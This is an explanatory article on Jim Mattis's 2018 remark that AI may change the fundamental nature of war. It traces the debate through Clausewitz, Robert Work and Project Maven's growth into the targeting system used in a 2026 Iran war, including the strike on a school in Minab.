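# Jim Mattis's 2018 remark that AI may change the fundamental nature of war

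## What Mattis said and the belief he doubted

On 17 February 2018 Jim Mattis, then US Secretary of Defense, told reporters that artificial intelligence had made him doubt his long-held belief that the fundamental nature of war never changes. Mattis was a retired Marine general known as a serious reader of military history. Many American officers share the belief, which depends on a distinction between war's nature and its character. The nature of war is the set of features people hold to be common to every war, such as violence, fear, chance and political purpose. The character of war is how people fight at a given time, and it changes with technology, terrain and society. The machine gun and the aeroplane changed war's character, but on the orthodox view no invention can change its nature.

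Mattis made no forecast and said he did not have the answers. Three developments are relevant to his doubt: the AI programme that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) ran in 2017 and 2018, the growth of its Project Maven from software for drone video into a system that staff used in the 2026 Iran war, and weapons that pick targets without an operator. How far they support him depends on exactly what he doubted, and his full answer was longer and less tidy than the line newspapers quoted.

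### The answer on the plane

Mattis was talking informally with reporters on his flight home from the Munich Security Conference. The Department of Defense's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.* is the official transcript. Most of the session concerned NATO budgets, Turkey, Syria and soldiers who could not deploy. One reporter asked about competition with Russia and China, and then asked whether, if war is essentially human, AI makes it less human or not human at all.

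Mattis began by distinguishing the fundamental nature of war from its character. The nature of war, he said, is "almost like H2O", presumably meaning that water is the same compound as ice or steam. He listed its ingredients as equipment, technology, courage, competence, the integration of capabilities, fear and cowardice, which together make war unpredictable. The character of war changes all the time. "An old dead German called it ..." Mattis said, because it adapts to its time, to technology and to terrain. The German was Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose unfinished book *On War* military colleges still teach.

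Technology appears in both definitions. People who distinguish war's nature from its character normally treat technology as part of its character, and Mattis's argument makes more sense that way, because he was troubled by the possible loss of the human elements.

He then called the "unmanned aerial vehicle" one of the most misnamed weapons in the American arsenal. One person flies it from the ground while another stands at their shoulder, others receive its sensor data, and still others decide whether it carries bombs or cameras. "It's not unmanned," he said, because a drone probably takes more people to fly than an ordinary aircraft. He considered AI "fundamentally different" because such machines learn and adapt quickly and are "somewhat just released".

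Mattis said he did not know whether that would remove part of war's nature, but the reason he gave suggested it would not. He said a human will do something at some point, even if only to "open the garage door and let them out". If war were ever "completely on automatic pilot and we're all spectators", he said, it would no longer serve a political purpose, and conflict is a social problem that needs human solutions. He mentioned the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology experts, as better placed to see where this was going than officials with a "legacy mindset". He ended by saying that he was "questioning my original premise that the fundamental nature of war will not change".

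The press versions differ from the official transcript in small ways. Aaron Mehta, who covered the remark for Defense News, quotes Mattis as saying "You've got to question that now" where the transcript has "you've to question that now", and he puts the list of ingredients before the comparison with water. Neither change affects the meaning. Mehta also leaves out the garage door, which matters more because it was the only reason Mattis gave for thinking that war might stay human after all. His story keeps the automatic pilot and the closing doubt, so Mattis sounds more radical in it than he did on the plane. Robert Work, Mattis's deputy until the summer of 2017, had already voiced a similar suspicion.

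### Clausewitz's chameleon

The chameleon comes from the end of the first chapter of Clausewitz's *On War*, and Mattis used only half of the sentence. Clausewitz wrote in the German original, *Vom Kriege* (which his widow published in 1832), that war is not only a true chameleon but also, taken as a whole, a "wunderliche Dreifaltigkeit", a wondrous trinity of three forces. The first is violence, with the hatred and enmity behind it, which he compared to a blind natural drive. The second is the play of probability and chance, where courage and talent have room to act. The third is policy, since war is a political tool and so falls under reason. The three are usually shortened to passion, chance and policy, and Clausewitz linked passion mainly to the people, chance mainly to the commander and the army, and policy mainly to the government.

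A simpler version, in which the trinity is the state, the people and the armed forces, became standard in the United States after the strategist Harry Summers adopted it, as *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test* recounts. The historian Martin van Creveld then used that version to declare Clausewitz obsolete in an age of militias and terrorist groups. His argument was aimed at the three institutions, and the three forces are harder to dismiss because militias also feel hatred, face chance and pursue aims.

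Mattis, like many officers, took the chameleon as a picture of war's changing character. The original German doesn't fit that reading well, since Clausewitz called war a chameleon because it "in jedem konkreten Falle seine Natur etwas ändert" (changes its *nature* somewhat in each concrete case). Few English readers will notice this. In Michael Howard and Peter Paret's 1976 translation, which dominates in Britain and America, war slightly adapts "its characteristics". *No Guarantees When It Comes to War*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, quotes that line. In an older English version, war changes its colour.

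The historian Antulio Echevarria (2017) draws on passages like this one in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* to argue that Clausewitz thought changes in war's character could also change its nature. In 1812 Clausewitz drafted a statement explaining why he and some fellow officers were resigning rather than serve in the corps that Prussia owed Napoleon. It said that the nature of war had changed. Before the French Revolution, kings had fought cautiously, like two duellists settling an insult. The Revolution then put a whole angry nation into the field. Clausewitz made the same claim in an 1813 essay on militias, and in the second chapter of *On War*, which he revised between 1828 and 1830, he called war's nature "composite" and "variable". Echevarria reasons that a variable nature cannot be immutable. On his reading, usually only war's character changes, but occasionally its whole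 nature does.

Clausewitz's example is historically shaky. Echevarria himself points out that eighteenth-century wars were far bloodier than Clausewitz allowed. Frederick the Great put the battle deaths of the Seven Years' War at about 853,000. Modern historians think that figure is too high, but the war was still too bloody to be called a duel. Even so, the passages are hard to dismiss as evidence of what Clausewitz believed.

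An officer who holds the orthodox view can still find support in Clausewitz. Two paragraphs after comparing war to a chameleon, Clausewitz wrote that the three forces have deep roots in the subject and vary in size, and that a theory which ignored any one of them would at once contradict reality. Christopher Bassford, another Clausewitz scholar, stresses the forces' permanence, calling them "ever-present and constantly interacting" in a paper quoted in Zenpundit's *Bassford's Dynamic Trinitarianism Part I*. The AUSA essay takes a position between Bassford's and Echevarria's. It treats the three elements as fixed but the relationship among them as changing, and it calls the slogan that war's nature never changes dangerously wrong because it hides that change. Even Echevarria reports that Clausewitz thought eighteenth-century war had changed its nature in a way contrary to its *true* nature,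 which suggests that Clausewitz used "nature" in two senses.

Strachan (2022), in *Michael Howard and Clausewitz*, calls the trinity passage so compressed that people can read it in many ways. He also warns that Howard and Paret's English translation of *On War* sometimes adds the word "political" where the German lacks it. English readers can easily come away thinking that Clausewitz wrote about little except war as the continuation of policy by other means. He asserted that idea in the first chapter and developed it in the last part, on war plans, but it is almost absent from most of the book.

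The text supports a modest version of the orthodox belief, that every war contains some passion, some chance and some policy, in amounts that differ enormously. It does not support the stronger claim that war's nature never changes in any way. A war with less fear or hatred would not have surprised Clausewitz, who thought that even danger had largely faded from the battlefields of the eighteenth century. To change war's nature fundamentally, AI would have to remove passion, chance or policy altogether.

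### The original premise

The "premise" that Mattis was questioning appears in an email he wrote while preparing to take Marines back to Iraq. Business Insider's *This viral email from General James 'Mad Dog' Mattis* dates it to 20 November 2003. He was answering a colleague who had asked about officers "too busy to read". The historian Jill Russell published the email in 2013, and *The Mattis Book Club* (2013), a post on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS, reproduces its main paragraphs.

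Most of Mattis's email defends reading. Officers who do not read learn from experience, he wrote, so their men suffer while they learn. He also argued that a real understanding of history shows that soldiers face "NOTHING new under the sun". Some theorists of the time held that insurgents and other non-state fighters had brought in a "fourth generation" of war, whose nature had fundamentally changed. Mattis replied, "Not really". He thought the enemy in Iraq would not have puzzled Alexander the Great, and that officers had 5,000 years of other people's wars to learn from.

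Adam Elkus, whom Zenpundit's *Elkus on Mad Dogs and Military History* names as the writer of the CNAS post, admired Mattis but thought the argument that the nature of war has not changed in 5,000 years was weak. He doubted that anyone could know this, since ancient chroniclers got some of the most famous battles badly wrong. He allowed that Alexander's opponents and the militias of Iraq may all have been humans using force to impose their will, but thought this was of very little use to a commander. His main objection was the problem of induction: however often something has happened, there is no guarantee that it will happen again.

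This objection only slightly weakens the claim Mattis was making in 2003. He was telling officers that old campaigns could teach them about the next one, which was also a war between people. The objection is a serious one to the wider claim that war's nature *cannot* change, and AI makes it concrete. All the wars in those 5,000 years had human fighters, so they cannot show what happens when the fighters are machines. Mattis's doubt in 2018 amounts to conceding that his evidence did not cover this case, though he did not say that the premise was false.

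### Three conditions

Mattis's answer on the plane implies that war keeps its nature while human qualities such as fear shape the fighting, a person takes some deciding action, and the fighting serves a political purpose. These three conditions are an interpretation, as Mattis never set out a test or said whether losing one of them would be enough to change war's nature.

Fear, one of the ingredients Mattis listed, is easily confused with Clausewitz's passion, which is the hatred of whole peoples and is not on Mattis's list. Clausewitz groups the soldier's courage with chance and the army instead. A country could send only machines to the front and hate its enemy as much as ever. Fear is also difficult to abolish. If one side fights with robots, the people they shoot at are still afraid, and so are civilians nearby. Fear would vanish only if nobody on either side was within reach of the weapons.

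Mattis's example of a human decision was opening the garage door, which sets a very low bar. Somebody switches on every machine, so if opening the door is enough, almost any weapon would meet the condition, and the condition would rule out very little. If more is required, Mattis did not say how much a person must decide, or how close to the moment of killing.

His claim about political purpose is the weakest step in the answer. He moved directly from a war on automatic pilot to a war without a purpose, but the second does not follow from the first. After a crew launches a long-range missile, they can only watch for the half hour until it lands, yet the strike still has the political aim of the people who decided to fire. A campaign could instead last a month and use thousands of machines that choose their own routes and targets. A government that began it to win a province, and can call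 it off once the other side gives the province up, is still using force for a political end.

Mattis's inference holds only if people lose the power to start and stop the fighting. But if war is by definition an instrument of policy, then violence that serves nobody's policy is not war. War would have ended rather than changed its nature, and something else, perhaps just as deadly, would have replaced it. The automatic pilot, which seems to be Mattis's clearest example of war changing its nature, may therefore not be an example of war.

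Part of Mattis's worry still holds. Clausewitz wanted policy to influence a war continuously and to adjust its aims as the war's toll became clear. Leaders who can only start or stop a war have much less influence than that. If machines fight faster than a cabinet can meet, political control can shrink greatly without disappearing.

### Replies, and a war without fear

Within four months, the security scholar Lydia Kostopoulos took up the spectator problem in *War is Having an Identity Crisis* (2018), which dates the remark a year too early. She wrote that the nature of war would definitely change if autonomous weapons became the default, but concluded a few paragraphs later that one autonomous system fighting another is no longer war but "an expensive and highly technologically advanced cock fight". The second answer is better if policy is part of what war means. She also suggested that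 states could settle such disputes in a simulation and save the money, but the loser of a simulation still has an army, and so has every reason to ignore the result. Her more useful question was whether an autonomous system can understand the political objective it is fighting for, since a government with a clear purpose may still hand it to machines that pursue something else.

Peter Layton, a fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, wrote *The tenth man* while Mattis was still in office. He noted that both sides in the argument quote Clausewitz, but he thought the orthodox side also had an unstated picture of war as infantry taking ground, in fighting that an Athenian of 2,500 years ago would recognise. Mattis's reference to Alexander fits that picture fairly well. Others were also discussing whether war's nature could change. In March 2018, The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday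 Read* (2018) recommended a new article by Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University, who asked in its title whether this would happen in a "seventh military revolution".

Mattis returned to the subject after leaving office, in a webcast conversation with Michael Vickers, a former under secretary of defense for intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *Leadership & Strategy* (2021) announced the event for 28 January 2021, and its *The Video* (2021) linked to the recording five days later. According to Pincus's *General James Mattis and the Changing Nature of War*, Mattis repeated that technology can change the character of war and said he did not object to it if it was reliable. But he said that humans had fought the wars of the past, and that they had been frightened, brave, skilful and sometimes wrong. He asked, "What happens if we remove fear using robots and autonomous systems?" and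 how such a war could be stopped. He said technology had moved ahead of the legislators, philosophers and lawyers who used to set the rules. He still did not have the answers and left them to younger people.

This is a better question than the one about spectators because it involves a specific mechanism, fear, which helps to end fighting in at least two ways. Battles end when frightened soldiers break, surrender or refuse to advance. Governments and peoples make peace when they fear losing more than the prize is worth. Robots remove the first kind of fear on the side that uses them, but not the second so long as the enemy can still reach that side's cities, factories and rulers. The dangerous case is a side that loses only machines, because its government has much less reason to stop. That would make wars harder to end. Whether it would also change their nature depends on whether soldiers'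 fear is essential to war or has merely always been there.

Some other senior officers have since shared Mattis's doubt, and others have not. John Allen, also a retired Marine general, spoke in December 2021 about "hyperwar", in which machines shorten the cycle of observing and deciding almost to nothing. The summary by NSI (2021), a research consultancy, describes a growing potential for war's character and nature to blend as armies use more autonomous systems.

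Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, gave the orthodox answer at the 2025 Reagan National Defense Forum. "The nature of warfare never changes," he said in a panel transcribed in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), and he defined that nature as "the continuation of policy by other means". He treated AI as part of war's character, calling it the "megatrend" around all the others. His definition is much narrower than Mattis's. It leaves out fear and courage, so a war between robots would fit it as long as some government wanted something from the war. Yet Paparo also said that commanders should rely more on machines the more defensive the task, and should not "lose human agency over the offensive operations", which he evidently thinks could happen.

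## The Pentagon's AI work in 2017 and 2018

When Mattis spoke in February 2018, the Pentagon's most advanced AI in a war zone was software that found objects in drone video. Analysts had been using it for about ten weeks. It did not choose targets or fire weapons, so it was not the kind of machine that worried him on the plane. The software came from Project Maven, which Robert Work founded while he was Mattis's deputy. A few weeks later, Work argued publicly that AI would change the nature of war.

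### Drone video and Project Maven

The Pentagon had spent tens of billions of dollars on drones and their sensors, but it had far too few people to watch the footage. A single drone could produce many terabytes of data a day. Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's output, and that nobody looked at most of the rest.

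The footage was valuable when someone watched it. After a roadside bombing in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted the bomb and where they had gone. But much of the job was counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Thousands of people worked on drone video. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, thought adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

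Work founded the project on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to start with video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). He wanted programs that could detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst, built into existing systems in 90-day sprints. The team began with six people, none of them an AI expert. Outside specialists had advised the department to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) assured readers that this was "not SkyNet", the computer that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

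Maven's programs were neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People first label the objects in frames of video, for instance by drawing a box around a truck and marking it "truck". The network then receives a frame without the labels and predicts which objects are in it and where they are. Training software compares the prediction with the human labels and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can mark trucks in video that nobody has labelled. It tends to fail on scenes unlike its examples, so the labelled frames have to cover many altitudes, camera angles and resolutions.

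By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. The first programs were to recognise 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The team had to build its own computing clusters because the department's cloud systems could not handle the training. Allen put the project's cost at about $70 million.

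Analysts began using the programs in early December 2017, on real drone missions against ISIS in the Middle East. The software marked objects, but the analysts still had to work out what they meant. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that "AI will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

Allen called the result a "frankly incredible success" and reported strong praise from users. He gave no error rates, so it is hard to know how good the first programs were. He was more cautious about where the work would lead. He wrote that a mistake in counting cars matters little, but the same footage can help show whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore a lawful target.

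None of this gave Mattis much reason to doubt his long-held belief that the fundamental nature of war does not change. Maven's programs learned from labelled frames and improved when developers listened to analysts and supplied a better version, whereas the machines he had in mind would adapt by themselves. People still chose the targets, and the people under the drones had as much to fear as before. His doubt was about weapons he expected in the future, which Work had also been thinking about.

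### Work's "sin"

Work made his argument in May 2017 at an AI conference at the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland. Most of the military agreed that AI and robots would change how people wage war. According to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear*, Work said he was starting to believe "very, very deeply" that they would also change its nature. He knew of "no greater sin in the profession" than to say so, and he joked that he had waited until his boss, Mattis, "the warrior monk", was out of the country.

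Work summarised Clausewitz as describing the nature of war as a collision of will, fear, uncertainty and chance. He first asked how fear would "play out" when much of the action is between unmanned systems, but did not offer an answer. The reporter explained the reasoning behind the question by saying that classic theories of war assume fallible people, while a machine that makes decisions feels no fear, rage or pride.

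Robert Work was more definite about how AI would affect uncertainty in war. He predicted that "learning machines are going to give more and more commanders coup d'oeil". Clausewitz used this French term, roughly "a glance", for a great commander's ability to grasp at once what is happening on a battlefield. He and Napoleon thought that a few people were born with this gift and nobody else could acquire it. Work's prediction implies that good software might let an average general see what only a commander like Napoleon could have seen before.

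But Work also expected more surprise. Americans could estimate what a new Russian tank could do by watching it cross Red Square, but they would learn what an enemy's AI could do only in battle. "Surprise is going to be endemic," he said. No one had run enough AI systems together on one network to learn how they would interact, either. He proposed to rely on the Pentagon's slow and much-mocked testing process, which is meant to establish that a machine does what its makers expect every time. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher at the same conference, said that autonomous systems are hard to control because they are complex and adaptive. Breaking Defense added that people often cannot tell why a learning system made a decision, let alone predict its next one.

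Work's expectation of surprise weakens his case. If enemy AI makes battles less predictable, then chance, one of Clausewitz's three forces, remains and may even grow, which an orthodox officer can easily accept. Work's point about *coup d'œil* is a stronger challenge to the orthodox view, because both Clausewitz and Mattis counted human ability as part of war. If an officer's grasp of a battle comes from software that the enemy also has, personal talent matters less, though somebody still has to decide whether to believe the software. That leaves fear as the main support for Work's claim, and he had only asked a question about it.

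Work also said the Pentagon would not build weapons that choose their own targets. A person would not have to trigger each attack, but before launch, people would give the weapon a list of perhaps five targets in order of priority. If it could not find the fifth, it would have to dive into the ocean or destroy itself rather than attack something else.

People have to do much more under this rule than in Mattis's garage door example, since somebody must choose the targets as well as let the machine out. But the weapon still has to find and recognise each target by itself, perhaps long after launch, when the situation may have changed. Breaking Defense suggested that the weapons of an enemy without such a rule might shoot first. Work was confident that Americans and their machines, working together, would beat the AI of authoritarian states, but he admitted that there was no guarantee.

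A few months earlier, Work had used the orthodox formula. *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), published in *Joint Force Quarterly* on 26 January 2017, quotes him on the need to study how technology affected "the character, but not the nature, of war". The quote is weak evidence that Work changed his mind between January and May, because he was describing the agenda of Ashton Carter, Mattis's predecessor, and may have been giving Carter's view or just repeating a stock phrase. His words in May, "I am starting to believe", are better evidence that the idea was new to him.

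Work had already said much of what was in his May talk when Eliason interviewed him. He had spent years on what he called the Third Offset, an effort to strengthen deterrence against Russia and China by putting AI into the networks that link sensors to weapons. He told Eliason that surprise might be endemic for the next 20 or 30 years. He expected people to make every decision about offensive attacks, while machines might act alone in cyber defence, electronic warfare and probably missile defence, where attacks come too fast for people to react. But he said that people would need to "check in" on the matter in 30 years. He did not mention fear or *coup d'œil* in the interview. He added them in May to argue that war's nature would change.

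### Google's withdrawal

Maven relied on commercial companies, including Google, for its AI. Google's contract was small, reportedly worth about $9 million. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition calling on the company to end its work on the project, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*. Google announced on 1 June that it would back out, according to the Center's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*. It did so by letting the contract expire without renewing it.

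Cukor described Maven as a way to help analysts who had too much video to watch, while the Center for Public Integrity describes it as an effort to help analysts pick out military targets. Both descriptions are fair, because an analyst who finds a truck faster can also pass it on as a target faster.

The employees objected to their company's part in war, and the dispute had little to do with whether war's nature can change. But it adds to Mattis's point that an "unmanned" aircraft needs a lot of people. Maven also needed labellers and programmers, many of them civilians, and Google's programmers persuaded their employer to leave, though they could not stop the project. According to the Center, the dispute left the Pentagon "reeling" and looking for ways to win over Silicon Valley.

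### What Mattis did in office

Mattis's official work on AI dealt with competition, mostly with China and Russia, and with the Pentagon's own disorganisation, rather than the question he raised on the plane. In August 2017, while he was on a West Coast tour that included Amazon and Google, a WIRED reporter asked him whether the United States had military ambitions for AI like those China had recently announced. He replied that his department needed to do more with the technology, according to the passage that OODA Loop reprinted.

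Mattis's National Defense Strategy followed in January 2018, though the public has only the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018). The strategy made long-term competition with China and Russia the department's first priority. It also listed AI among the key technologies for future wars (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Ray, Forgey and Mathias (2020), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Across the Seven Joint Functions*, read the strategy as emphasising how technology will change the "character of war". His department had thus published a strategy that fitted the orthodox distinction between war's nature and its character a month before Mattis questioned that distinction in front of reporters. The strategy is weak evidence of his private opinion, since a secretary would be unlikely to raise philosophical doubts in such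 a document.

Mattis had suggested on the plane that the Defense Innovation Board could see further than officials could. The board's main advice on AI was about organisation. GovAI's *JAIC* says that in October 2016 the board recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" to promote applied AI research in the department. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, then also executive chairman of Google's parent company. In November 2017, in remarks reported by C4ISRNET, Schmidt warned that under Beijing's published plan China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He himself predicted that China would catch up sometime in the next five years, and he said America needed to "get our act together". This advice was about competing in AI, and it would not have helped Mattis decide whether AI might change the fundamental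 nature of war.

Mattis used the same phrase before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 April 2018, a year to the day after Work founded Maven (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Posture*, 2018). In his opening statement he listed AI with hypersonics, robotics and other technologies needed "to fight and win wars of the future". Senator Gary Peters then said that AI would "radically change warfare", noted that America's rivals were working hard on it, and asked about plans for a joint AI centre.

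Mattis said AI was "probably one of the leading efforts we have", but the department was paying for many separate projects, and some had produced nothing yet. It had taken him several months just to identify them all. He wanted results in three or six months, not three years. When Peters asked how the committee could help, Mattis said he would come back when the work was organised: "Right now, I think we need to get our act together." In reply to a question about Korea, he called war an "unpredictable phenomenon" and refused to say how long one might last, but he did not connect this with AI. This was the closest he came to discussing the nature of war that morning.

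In May 2018 Mattis sent President Trump a memo asking for a national AI strategy. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported on it in August. Edwards (2018) writes in *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* that it was meant to help the United States keep up with China and other countries. Mattis proposed a presidential commission that would inspire a "whole of country effort", as quoted by MeriTalk, and make the United States a leader in defence and in the broader "transformation of the human condition". The last phrase suggests that Mattis thought AI would change much more than weapons. But he was asking how America could lead that transformation, and the published extracts do not discuss how it might affect war.

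On 27 June 2018, Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor as deputy secretary and no relation to Maven's director, signed the order creating the centre Peters had asked about, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The department had roughly 600 AI projects at the time, by MeriTalk's count. The new centre would oversee almost all of them, although the armed services and defence agencies kept control of projects under $15 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the centre would also take over Maven and launch a first set of large projects within 90 days. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, told Breaking Defense that China was approaching AI as America had approached the moon landing.

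Some official statements looked beyond the race. In testimony to the Senate, Shanahan (2019), the general who had moved from Maven to run the new centre, promised work with other countries on the ethical, safe and lawful use of military AI. A country can decide how its army should behave without deciding whether war's nature has changed. In the summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense also said it would study the technology's "implications" and begin learning about its impact on defence. The department did not raise Mattis's question, although this work could have included it.

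## Project Maven from 2018 to the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American staff worked through their targets with the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven's drone-video software. The system combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff find, rank and assign targets. It is a decision-support system, meaning it recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. The war therefore tested Mattis's condition that a person takes some deciding action. The hardest case came on the first day, when a missile that was almost certainly American hit a girls' school.

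### How the software grew

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over Google's part of the work. Maven still recognised objects in video, but its larger task became combining different kinds of data. A drone video of a truck, a radio signal from the same truck and a satellite photograph of the road arrive in different formats, often on separate computer systems. The Maven Smart System converts them to a common format and shows them on one map. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the system replaced eight or nine others that commanders used to consult.

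In 2022 the Pentagon announced that Maven would move to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered it moved again, to Stanley's office. He also wanted Maven to become a "program of record", with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. In May 2025 the Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on its Maven Smart System contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, far above the value of Google's small contract. Use of Maven had also spread beyond a few teams of video analysts. The Marine Corps had the system, NATO had bought its own version, and the US Army planned to build it into its training.

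There is little public evidence of how well Maven worked before 2026. It supplied targeting information for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, according to RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026). In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. The 2026 version may have done better, since a system that draws on many sources can catch some of the mistakes it would make with one camera. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. According to the headline, harm rose when the AI arrived, but the rise could have had other causes.

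In late 2024, Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, was added to the system. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read and summarise reports and answer questions about them. By reported figures, image recognition had already raised capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to about 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000.

Accounts conflict over what Claude did in the war. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic said Claude did not draw up lists of targets, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. Both accounts could be partly true if Claude sorted and summarised entries that analysts or other software had already produced, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

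### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose Iranian soldiers park a missile launcher beside a road. Satellites, drones, radars and listening equipment record the area, and people decide which areas deserve the most attention. The Maven Smart System then merges the recordings into one picture. In the Council on Foreign Relations panel transcript *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, says the system draws on about 170 sources.

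A neural network trained on labelled images like those from 2017 draws a coloured box around a possible launcher. The software has only matched a pattern, so an analyst has to decide whether the box contains a launcher, a lorry or a decoy, and can look at other intelligence about the same place.

If the analyst thinks the launcher is worth attacking, it becomes a proposed target. The software can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. People choose the criteria, and an operator can reject an entry or change the order.

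To help choose a weapon, the software then compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on the Pentagon's public demonstrations. It can also recommend a munition and a direction of attack. A person picks one of the options.

Someone with authority must then approve the strike. Shanahan says this is usually a three-star commander, while very sensitive targets may go to a four-star officer, the defense secretary or the White House. Officers call the launcher a dynamic target because it might drive away, and the process may take less than ten minutes. A deliberate target, such as a headquarters, is vetted in advance and may stay in a database for years.

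After approval, the operator sends the order from the same screen and watches the result through drones or other sensors. The software can then go through the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

Shanahan joked that the interface amounted to "right-click to kill". His fellow panellist Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compared it to repackaged business software. Shanahan also said it was a fair question how much of the system is AI and how much is ordinary software for matching data.

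A person is involved at every stage, but the later stages depend on work done earlier. The commander sees a proposed target with a label and a recommended weapon, and has little time to check the original photographs. If the label is wrong and nobody checked it earlier, the commander's approval will not correct it.

### More than 13,000 targets

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the joint attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Experts cited by RTÉ put the scale of these strikes at roughly twice that of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. American forces had made about 5,500 strikes after 11 days, according to Harding's *AI at war in Iran*. On 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

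Strikes averaged 500 a day over the first 11 days and, if strikes and targets are roughly comparable, fell to fewer than 300 a day over the next 27. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) links almost all of the American strikes to Maven. Staff also used the system to manage targets they already had, so this does not mean that AI discovered almost all of the targets.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said on 11 March that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He added that "the final decision is always made by a human", who chooses what to strike and when, and what to leave alone.

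Critics have tried to work out how long that human had for each decision. Feldstein estimated about 70 seconds on the first day. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, used an average of 500 targets a day and arrived at just under three minutes. Both estimates divide time by the number of targets, and assume that one person reviews every target in turn, around the clock, on the day of the strike. Even on Feldstein's assumption, 1,000 targets in 24 hours would allow 86 seconds each. But several teams can work at once, and staff had vetted many of the opening targets before the war. At these rates no single commander could have examined each target closely, but the estimates don't measure how long anyone spent on a particular one. For the school in Minab, it is more important to know when anyone last checked the target.

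### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a Revolutionary Guards base, in a building that had once been part of it. The school was hit in the first few hours of the war, as parents were hurrying to take their children home. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead in the early days, and a Bloomberg investigation in September counted at least 123 children among the dead.

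Independent analysts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which the US military uses, and American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the building was on an American target list. One said the list described it as a factory. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

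Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause of the school strike. A preliminary Central Command assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school, Klare reports. Plenty of public information showed that it had. Satellite photographs also showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but a reviewer would have had to compare old and new pictures to notice them.

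Reports of ignored warnings are less certain. The Los Angeles Times reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note went unread because the military's systems did not share data. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites a July CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on targets in Iran was old. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story, though here it was repeating an American broadcaster. If these reports are right, the first failure was one of record-keeping, and the second was a decision to proceed despite a warning.

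The role of AI is the most disputed part. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime". Shanahan agreed, though he admitted he had few facts. He believed the building was a deliberate target in an existing database, that people had failed to notice the change, and that Central Command probably had too few targeting experts. In Klare's account of the preliminary assessment, however, the building entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

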